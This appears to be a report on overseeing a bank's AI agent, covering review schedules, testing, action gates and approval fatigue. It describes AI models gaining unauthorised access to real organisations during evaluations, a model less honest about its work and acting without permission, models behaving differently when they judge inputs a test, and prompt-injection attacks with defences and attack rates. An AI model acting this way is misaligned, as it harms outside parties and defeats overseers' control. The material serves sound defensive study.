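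A second check is worth less than the first. If an automatic check has already stopped 90% of the harmful actions, a person who catches 90% of the remainder adds $4.50 of value instead of $45. The person adds even less if both checks tend to miss the same cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that approval fatigue also lowers a reviewer's catch rate. A bank that applies the rule to each action separately may adopt thousands of checks that would each be worth making only if the others didn't exist.

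*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting the points of human decision by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and the rule is one way to put numbers on that advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation to find what share of an agent's actions should go without review. Under the simple rule, even a perfect check is not worth making if it costs more than the expected harm. In this model it sometimes is, because a mistake in one unreviewed action can spread to later ones. The best plan is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm per action is about a third of the cost of review, 92% when it is four-fifths, and all of them when it is above the cost of review. Those percentages depend on how fast errors are assumed to spread, and the model treats actions as interchangeable,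 which the bank's are not. But the effect is plausible, as the danger of a closure soon after an address change suggests.

### Assumptions that an AI agent may break

*An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) states the usual assumptions for a production process: only inspection reveals its state, it does not correct itself, and faults arrive at random at a known constant rate. A foundry that has made the same casting for years can estimate that rate from its records. The rate is harder to estimate for the bank's agent, because the agent's model and instructions keep changing and the bank's records contain only the faults that somebody found.

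Even if a year of reviews that would catch every fault finds none, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, since at that rate about one year in twenty passes without a fault. When the chance of failure is unknown, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a minimax schedule, which keeps the cost as low as possible in the worst case. A cautious bank might do something simpler and use the highest fault rate it finds believable. Assuming three faults a year instead of two shortens the interval between reviews to 31 days, so this caution adds little cost.

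Faults in software also tend to arrive with updates. *Exact economic design of nX charts for general time in-control distributions* tried several patterns of fault arrival in Duncan's examples and found that the best design hardly changed when samples were frequent. The exact pattern of random arrivals may therefore matter little, but the bank knows the dates of updates and can schedule reviews to follow them. Suppose that the agent's two faults a year each arrive with one of two updates. A review one week after each update would cost $8,000 a year, and the faults would do $14,000 of harm before the reviews caught them. The total of $22,000 is less than a third of the cost of the best regular schedule. This only works for faults that show up within a week and come from changes the bank knows about, so the bank would still need some reviews at other times.

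The model also assumes that a fault does the same harm every day. If customers tell one another about an easy refund, the daily loss grows. Suppose it starts at nothing and rises by $100 every day, so that it reaches $1,000 on day 10. The best interval is then 28 days, and doubling it raises the yearly cost by 67%, compared with 25% when the daily loss is constant. *Suboptimal Poisson checking processes with a bounded loss function* (1997) considers the opposite case, in which the total loss stops growing after a certain delay. A cap on the total refunds under any one instruction would have roughly this effect for the bank.

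A more serious problem is that a few faults may cause most of the harm. Suppose that 99 faults in 100 cost $100 a day and the other costs $90,100. The average is $1,000, so the right interval is still 38 days. But a bank that has seen only 20 faults has an 82% chance of never having seen the expensive kind. If it hasn't, it would estimate the cost at $100 a day and review every 121 days. An expensive fault would then last about 60 days on average and cost $5.4 million. If a loss of that size could ruin the bank, minimising the average yearly cost is the wrong aim, and the bank should first ask what limits would make such a loss impossible.

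Even a bank that knows every figure and follows the formula exactly can make the same mistake, and review far too seldom, if it leaves outsiders' losses out of *h*. If a fault costs the bank $100 a day and its customers $900, a bank that counts only its own losses will also choose 121 days. The cheapest schedule always allows some harm, and it allows more when review is expensive. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulations where risk comes in bursts and control passes between an AI system and a person. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline reduced the time under human control, and incidents rose from about 5.1 to 6.2 in runs that began with the AI in charge. The bank gets all of the saving from a cheaper schedule, while its customers may bear most of the harm.

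## Before deployment: classification, testing and approval

A fault the bank finds before release has not yet harmed a customer. But testers and validators have limited time, so the bank should use the risk tier to decide how much time to spend on each use of AI. It might take AI that answers balance questions and AI that closes accounts through the same seven steps, but the effort at each step would differ between the two.

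| Step | Answering balance questions (low tier) | Closing accounts (high tier) |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Owner, purpose, supplier | Also tools, data sources, known limits and approved uses |
| Rate | The owner proposes a tier and a reviewer glances at it | A reviewer outside the team checks every score |
| Limit | The agent can read only the balance of the customer who has logged in | A separate permission, a daily cap, and no closure within 30 days of an address change |
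| Test | 3,000 questions, which a program marks against the bank's records | 3,000 requests, which people mark, plus attempts to trick the agent |
| Challenge | A colleague outside the team reads the results | Validators run tests of their own and can insist on changes |
| Approve | The head of customer service | A senior risk committee |
| Release | To everyone, after a week's trial with staff | In stages, starting with proposals that the agent cannot carry out |

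### From the register to release

Every later step depends on the register, because an institution won't test a system it doesn't know about. OSFI expects institutions to survey their departments for new models instead of waiting for owners to report them. It also wants the register to list the approved uses of any model with more than negligible risk. If an engineer later proposes having the agent judge overdrafts too, a reviewer can see at once that nobody approved that use.

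The rating at this stage is provisional. If it is too low, the review will be shallow and less likely to catch the error. The bank can reduce this problem by having someone outside the team check the rating before anyone plans the tests.

Teams should set limits on an agent's tools and data before most of the testing, because they don't need to test capabilities the agent won't have. They may need to tighten those limits if the tests reveal a weakness.

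For the independent challenge, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies put more weight on the rigour and effectiveness of the review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so the bank may need more than a separate validation department. Validators who only read the developers' test results may miss the same cases the developers missed.

The approver then decides whether the agent is fit for its intended use. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if compensating measures are in place, or if the people responsible justify using the model anyway. For account closures, the bank would do better to insist on a compensating measure, because a justification does not protect customers.

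Staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first offered its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview and said it would continue testing during the preview as it worked towards broader availability. If the bank had applied the faulty refund instruction to only a tenth of its customers, it would have lost about $3,600 by day 22 instead of $36,000. But one extra hotel refund a day is harder to notice than ten, so someone has to read the records of a small first stage more closely.

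A small stage also produces little evidence about rare actions. The agent closes ten accounts a day across all customers, so a release to a tenth of them would take 300 days to produce 300 closures. The bank might therefore begin with a shadow stage, in which the agent proposes a decision on every closure request while staff decide independently and compare the results. That would produce 300 comparisons in a month without the agent closing any accounts.

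### When the need is urgent

The Federal Reserve and its partners say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but they accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people involved, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This guidance does not cover agents, but the advice applies well to them.

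Suppose thieves steal account numbers from a payroll company, and 500 customers a day ask the bank to close their accounts before the validators have finished their work. Closer monitoring would not help a customer whose rent payment has already failed, so the bank should limit which accounts the agent can close and how many. It could let the agent close at most 50 accounts a day, and only those with no scheduled payments and no salary coming in. It could also make the permission expire after two weeks. Otherwise, the emergency arrangement may become permanent because nobody finishes the validation.

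### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent passes all *n* of its tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p* the solution is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred clean tests therefore put the bound at 3%, and 3,000 put it at 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. If the agent fails one of them, the bank needs about 47,000 tests to support the same claim, and with two failures about 63,000.

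The agent takes 730,000 actions a year, so even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 73 failures a year. If the testers choose requests in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, only 150 of the 30,000 tests will be account closures. By the same formula, 150 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2% among closures. The agent closes 3,650 accounts a year, so that rate would also mean 73 failures, and all 73 could be wrongly closed accounts.

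The testers would do better to set the number of tests for each action by its tier. If 3,000 closure tests produce no errors, the bound falls to between three and four wrong closures a year. Lowering it to one a year would take about 11,000 error-free tests, which is roughly a year of one person's work if each test takes ten minutes to mark. For the most harmful actions, a bank can rarely run enough tests to prove that the agent is safe enough, so it will need another check at the moment of action.

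The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. A tester might write 300 situations and have a program reword each one a hundred times. If the agent's success depends only on the situation, those 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300, so the bound is 1%.

The rewordings are still useful because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They also distinguish the ability to succeed under given conditions from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. An agent that handles a certain closure correctly 95% of the time will usually pass a single test of it, but has only about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row. The bank therefore needs to test many different situations, several times each.

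The source of the situations also matters. A tester who invents them could write 30,000 without thinking of a hotel. Hotel guests make ten of the agent's 2,000 daily requests, or 1 in 200. A random sample of 600 real requests therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs, but somebody would still have to recognise that the refund was wrong.

Random samples predict deliberate fraud poorly, because an impostor looks for a request that works and then repeats it. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among ordinary customers could fail far more often for someone who has found a sentence that makes it skip a step. High-tier uses therefore need testers who try to cause failures, and the bank should count their results separately, because 3/*n* does not apply to them.

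When the engineers fix a failure, they have to test the fix on new cases. If they keep adjusting the agent until it passes the old 30,000 cases, passing mainly shows that it can handle those cases.

### Tests that reached real organisations

A test can itself do harm if the test environment is connected to the real world. Suppose the bank runs 30,000 tests on a copy of its systems, but an engineer forgot to disconnect the copy from the live payment system. If refunds made up their usual share of the tests, there would be 1,350 of them. At $180 each, the bank would pay out $243,000 before anyone had approved the agent.

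Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had more serious incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. An outside partner had built the test environments. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for general release, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

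Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in total. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that this incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone undetected even longer, since January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

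Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow several rules:

- They verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.
- They tell the model what it may and may not touch, as an instruction ("do not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment ("you have no internet access").
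- They confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that faces an impossible task often looks for other routes.
- They monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

The bank can apply the same lesson by giving the test environment its own entry in the register and rating it by what the agent could reach if the isolation failed. Testing how the agent answers balance questions requires little more than invented customers. But before each test of refunds or account closures, someone should try to reach the live payment system from the test environment and confirm that they can't.

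### When a model treats its surroundings as a test

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly. In a second account of the incidents, in September, Anthropic explained that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. But by September it thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that they were not, and too willing to cause harm to finish the task.

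Anthropic simulated the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. In the simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted harmfully in roughly 30% of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

The newer models were right about that, which makes the 30% hard to interpret. They might hold back on real systems, in which case the test overstates the danger. But a model that is quick to decide it is in a simulation may do the same inside a real company. For Mythos 5, the evidence favours the second, more worrying interpretation. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the original incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

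The error can also go the other way. If a model behaves better when its inputs show signs of a test, its test results will be too good. The bank's testers could easily introduce such signs, for example by using customers with names like "Test 14" and accounts that all opened on the same day.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* measure how easily records of an automated audit can be told apart from real use, and whether giving the auditor resources from a real deployment makes the audit more realistic. The bank could test with past conversations, changing the names, and the requests in the shadow stage are already real. Neither fully solves the problem, and Anthropic regards building tests that represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

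### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A check before release led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal about the decision in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the report, Jain said that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

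The model had nevertheless become better at finishing difficult tasks without help and less likely to give up on them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and making it persistent. Averaging test results is as risky as averaging risk scores, because the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss of honesty. The bank should therefore set a separate pass mark for each property that matters.

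The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had passed its tests, which included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI reported that it respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model. A good result for one version evidently did not guarantee one for the next.

The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop a release at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence of how strict the standard was. OpenAI built the model, tested it and made the decision, and an outsider would need the pass marks and scores to judge the standard. The decision also covered only public release, while Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. A bank should therefore register and rate an agent as soon as it can act on anything real,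 even if its only users are the engineers building it.

### Which changes should reopen approval

An approval covers the system that the approver saw. Five kinds of change can make it out of date:

- A new model version can behave differently everywhere, including on tasks that nobody meant to change.
- A new tool gives the agent actions that nobody has tested.
- A new permission makes existing actions more harmful, for example by raising the refund limit from $500 to $5,000.
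- A new user group brings different requests. Business customers may ask the agent to close an account from which they pay forty employees.
- A new purpose changes what an error costs.

New instructions also belong on the list, because one caused the hotel refunds. OSFI calls for a modified model to be reviewed again and its rating reassessed. When a bank extends a model to a new use, the Federal Reserve and its partners suggest considering further analysis of that use and reviewing the existing controls.

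When a change reopens approval, the bank doesn't always have to repeat every test. For a new tool, it can test the actions the tool makes possible and any combinations that look dangerous, such as an address change followed by a closure. Even correcting a spelling mistake in an instruction needs a test, because these models are so sensitive to wording, but a short automatic one may be enough. A new model version needs the full set of tests, and the bank should run the old and new versions on the same cases.

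Even then, a small difference between versions may be due to chance. Suppose the old version fails 10 tests out of 1,000 and the new one fails 15. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. If the failures were 100 and 150 out of 10,000, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 500 comparisons. A bank that tests each new version on 1,000 cases could therefore accept several small declines in a row because it couldn't distinguish any of them from chance.

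If the bank rents the model from a supplier, the supplier may replace the version behind the same name without the bank knowing. The bank can ask in the contract for a fixed version and for notice of any change, and it can run a small set of tests every day to catch unannounced changes.

Small edits can also add up to an agent very different from the approved one. To prevent this, a reviewer should compare each proposed version with the last approved version, rather than with the version currently running.

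## At the moment of action: allowing, blocking and asking

The bank needs an execution-time control for the mistakes that testing misses. This is usually a gate, a component outside the agent that receives every action the agent proposes and either allows it, blocks it or asks a person.

### One refund at the gate

Suppose a hotel guest tells the agent that she has paid twice. The agent can't send money itself. It can only propose a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as refunding $180 to a specific account for a specific charge. The gate then handles the request.

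1. The gate intercepts the call. Only the gate has the password to the payment system, so the agent has no other way to reach the money.
2. It looks up the relevant facts in the bank's records, such as who has logged in, whether the charge exists and how much the bank has already refunded to this customer. It doesn't rely on the agent's description of them.
3. It applies fixed rules. The account must belong to the customer who has logged in, the refund can't exceed the original charge, and a person must approve anything above $500.
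4. An automatic reviewer, in this case a second language model, reads the customer's messages and the proposed call, and judges whether she asked for this refund.
5. The gate combines the results. A single "block" stops the call. Otherwise a single "ask" sends it to a person as an approval prompt, and the refund goes ahead only if every check allows it.
6. It logs the call, the facts and the decision before anything else happens, so the bank can't make a payment that has no record.
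7. It makes the payment, or returns a refusal to the agent with the reason. The agent can then explain this to the customer or propose something else.

The hotel guest's refund passes every check because the amount is small, the account is hers, she asked for the money, and no rule covers card holds.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction in an agent's prompt does not enforce anything. If the bank relied on a sentence in the prompt forbidding refunds above $500 without approval, the model would usually follow it, but nobody could verify that it would do so for every input an attacker might try, and the instruction would leave no record of a decision for an auditor to check. Even if the agent ignored the limit only once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker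 who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through.

The agent may also mistake text in a customer's document for an order, and attackers plant such text to exploit this, a technique called prompt injection. In an example that Surapani and colleagues constructed, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise her week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email her salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up her salary and then send the email. The gate denies both calls, even if no filter has recognised the invitation as malicious, because the user's request permitted the assistant only to read her calendar.

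The instruction is still worth writing, since an agent that usually obeys it sends fewer bad proposals to the gate, but relying on it alone is a mistake. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that some coding agents are supposed to follow rules their users write in a plain text file. They compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave.

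The position of the gate also matters. A gate inside the agent's software can use the whole conversation, but another program might reach the payment system without passing through it. A check inside the payment system covers every payment but may receive only a valid request for $180. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. The bank might enforce the $500 limit in the payment system and run the conversation reviewer closer to the agent.

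### Fixed rules, risk scores and model reviewers

| Check | What it uses | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as a $500 limit | The details of the call and the bank's records | Almost nothing per call, plus the work of keeping the rules up to date | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Risk score | Several warning signs, such as a large amount or a recent address change, added into one number | Little per call, plus the work of choosing weights | A serious warning sign that has too little weight on its own |
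| Model reviewer | The conversation as well as the call | A delay and a fee for every call | Requests it misreads, and attacks whose wording persuades it |

A fixed rule produces the same result every time, but it can't determine whether "get rid of my old account" refers to the customer's savings account or her current account. A model reviewer can use the rest of the conversation to infer which one she probably means, though it will sometimes be wrong.

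Adding up warning signs can hide a serious one, just as averaging risk scores can. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a software vendor's example of a program that quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for a password scores only 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so the program lets it through.

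Zabolotnii compared a score of this kind with a rule that requires an action to pass every check. On 174 constructed cases from software development, the score, with its published example weights, let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With weights tuned in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the stricter rule. But the two are certain to agree only if the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. Any one warning sign then stops the action, so the score works as a list of separate rules. On 124 further cases, which another company's model wrote blind, the stricter rule let through 35 of 79 harmful actions because none of its checks looked for the problem. The cases are synthetic, so these proportions may not carry over to a real system, but the relationship between the threshold and the weights does.

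It seems best to use fixed rules for actions the agent must never take, and a score only to decide which permitted actions a person should see. Surapani and colleagues recommend the same division.

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 commercial agent systems asked people to approve actions as they came up. They found none that used a model to judge each action against the user's request, but that finding is already out of date.

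### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either. In auto mode, a model decides whether to allow most of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

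An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sets out the order of the checks. The software first allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user has specifically permitted. It sets aside any permission broad enough to let the agent run any program, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the automatic reviewer. Next, it allows edits to files inside the user's project, because programmers keep a history of those files and can inspect the changes later. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to the reviewer.

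The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage and never reach the slower second one.

Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to agree. It also removes web pages and other results that the agent has received, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. These removals also hide useful facts from the reviewer. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or invented it. Anthropic has since added some facts back, such as whether the agent is about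 to send code to a public or private place.

The reviewer treats anything the agent decided to do on its own as unauthorised. A user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) has not clearly agreed to delete copies on a shared server, so the reviewer should block that deletion. The reviewer should refuse some actions even if the user asks for them. These hard denials cover sending code or passwords to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

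After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method, so a wrong block usually leads to only one retry. But this also gives a badly behaved agent more attempts, so after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action, or shuts down if no user is present. The limit of twenty applies even if an agent avoids three blocks in a row by taking a harmless action after every second block.

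The bank can't copy auto mode's practice of treating the user's messages as evidence of what she has authorised. That makes sense when she is working on her own project, but the bank's customer may be an impostor, and even a genuine customer can't authorise a refund that the bank doesn't owe her. The bank's reviewer should use the customer's messages only to learn what she wants, and should apply the bank's rules to decide whether she can have it.

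### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. Because the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, a gate that examines only this call would not detect a problem.

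The proposed solution is a monitor that records where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it. When the agent tries to send report.csv, the monitor can find the invoice rows behind it and compare them with the user's restriction. If the records are incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

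Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor with two small language models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. Without the gate, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 runs. With the gate blocking both violations and unknowns, these numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of what had accumulated. When the records had gaps, the gate blocked so many unknowns that agents finished only 77% of harmless tasks. These results are based on 24 attack scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves.

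The bank's rule against closing an account within 30 days of an address change is a simple check of this kind. It works only if the gate can look up the account's history, and it covers only the one combination somebody thought of.

A human reviewer also needs the history. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and includes one sentence on what the action would do combined with the earlier steps. Their trial with 80 volunteers was too small to establish that the screen leads to fewer bad approvals than a plain log of the same facts.

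### Totals that build up over many calls

An agent can also do harm by repeating one permitted action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the AI company Perplexity that limits totals as well as single actions. Before a task begins, a language model turns the user's request into limits, for example that the agent may email only one address, transfer at most $200 at a time and send no more than three emails. The system also uses records of similar harmless tasks to limit which tools the agent may use, how many calls it may make, how many of those calls may change something, and how much text it may process. By default, it sets each of the last three limits at the level that 95% of the past tasks stayed within.

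An ordinary program with no language model then checks every call and keeps the counts. It blocks a call that breaks a limit from the user's request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If the agent passes one of the limits based on past counts, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half to avoid interrupting the agent constantly.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks that try to hijack an agent through planted text.

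| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

On AgentDyn, limits on single actions, taken from the user's request, reduced the attack success rate to 22.4%. Adding the request's limits on totals lowered it to 9.1%, adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding limits based on past counts lowered it to 1.4%. Du and colleagues repeated this analysis in one part of DTap, where the limits based on past counts stopped no further attacks. Attackers who tailored their text to RATION raised their success rate there from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks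 tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes to be trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

The bank would have to change how RATION's limit grows and what it counts. The limit grows by half after each interruption, so after six it is more than eleven times its original size, which may be acceptable for the number of calls but not for money. RATION also counts within a single task, and the hotel refunds were 200 separate tasks, so the gate would have to add up refunds across conversations. If it paused any new instruction once refunds under that instruction reached $3,600, it would hold the 21st hotel refund on day 5, or an earlier one if genuine duplicates had used up part of the limit. The gate should also count each refund when it allows it, not when the payment finishes. Otherwise, it could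 check ten simultaneous conversations against the same unused limit.

### What an approval covers, and what happens if nobody answers

The gate has to compare the call it is about to carry out with the one the reviewer approved, because an agent could get approval for a $180 refund and then submit it as $1,800 or to a different account. Zabolotnii proposes that an approval should lapse if anything in the reviewed record changes before the action, including the rules in force and the version of the component that produced the proposal. The gate can store a digital fingerprint of the approved call and accept each approval only once, so that the agent can't pay the $180 twice.

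A fingerprint can also cover too much. If correcting a comma in the agent's message to the customer voids the approval, the reviewer will have to check the same refund again. The bank should include only details that could change the reviewer's decision, such as the amount, the account and a recent change of address.

In Zabolotnii's scheme, if a required reviewer is unavailable or misses the deadline, the system must defer the action or stop, and never approve it automatically. Otherwise an impostor could succeed by sending a request at night, when no reviewer is available, or by flooding the queue. After the payroll theft, for example, reviewing 500 closure requests a day at ten minutes each would take 83 hours a day. The gate should therefore check the length of the queue before anyone is promised a decision.

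Waiting can do harm too. A customer who wants to close her account because thieves are emptying it can't wait until Monday. For such cases the bank needs a fallback it can easily reverse. It could block transfers to new recipients, while still letting her rent go out, until a person has decided whether to close the account.

### Making actions easier to undo

An organisation can use lighter checks for actions that are easy to reverse, as auto mode does for edits inside a project.

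The bank could do the same for closures by adding a holding period. Suppose it notifies the customer and keeps the account working for seven days after the agent accepts a closure. The expected loss per closure is $50, as in the earlier example. If customers stop 95% of wrong closures during the week, the expected loss falls to $2.50, and a human check that costs $13 is no longer worthwhile. The holding period fails if an impostor has changed the customer's contact details and receives the notice. The bank should therefore also send a notice to the old address, and keep the human check for accounts whose details have changed recently.

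A holding period would also have caught the hotel refunds, provided that the gate checked the account again before paying. After a week, the hotel's hold would normally have disappeared and left a single charge, so the gate could have cancelled the refund without a reviewer and without anyone having anticipated the problem with hotels. Customers with genuine duplicate charges would have waited a week for their money.

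An agent limited to drafts can write a letter to a customer, but somebody else has to send it. An action can be undone only if the earlier state can be restored. The bank can restore a customer's old address if it has kept a copy, but it should also wait some days before posting a new card to the new address. Programmers may have no copy to restore when a command discards work they have not yet saved to the project's history. Anthropic now shows auto mode's reviewer whether there is any such work before it decides. A spending cap limits how much the bank can lose permanently, though it doesn't make any payment reversible.

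None of these measures helps if the agent can shorten the holding period or raise its own cap. Auto mode's default rules block changes to the agent's own permissions, and the bank's gate should do the same.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people in charge must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under a recital, which explains the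 law's purpose, systems should also have built-in limits that they can't override, where appropriate. A gate outside the agent is one way to provide these limits.

Some products ask for the user's consent only once, before the agent starts. Surapani and colleagues argue that this can't meet Article 14, because it gives nobody a way to intervene or interrupt once the work has begun. The article's wording about oversight during use supports them. However, this is an argument by engineers, and as far as their review shows, no court has ruled on it. They also acknowledge that the Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the technical design open. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) points out that consent in advance also conflicts with the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs, since nobody knows beforehand what a flexible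 agent will need.

But Article 14 doesn't call for an approval prompt at every action either. The bank's agent would probably fall under it only if it also judged creditworthiness. Even then, the bank could let it answer balance questions without prompts, as long as a trained person could follow what it was doing and stop it. Stopping it in a safe state may be harder. If someone presses the stop button after the agent has posted a closing cheque but before it has closed the account, the customer could spend the same money twice. The bank has to decide in advance which half-finished actions its systems will complete and which they will undo.

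## Too much manual review: what happens to human approval under load

When the bank's gate sends an action to a person for approval, the bank benefits only if that person refuses harmful actions. In the earlier example, a $13 human check was worth making if reviewers caught 90% of harmful actions, but not if they caught 15%. In the largest experiment so far on approval prompts for AI agents, people caught slightly less than 15%.

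### One dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in Claude Code, which prompted them to approve commands during the session. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

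People stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer judges most commands, blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Testers therefore stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding human review after auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall rate, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

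The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

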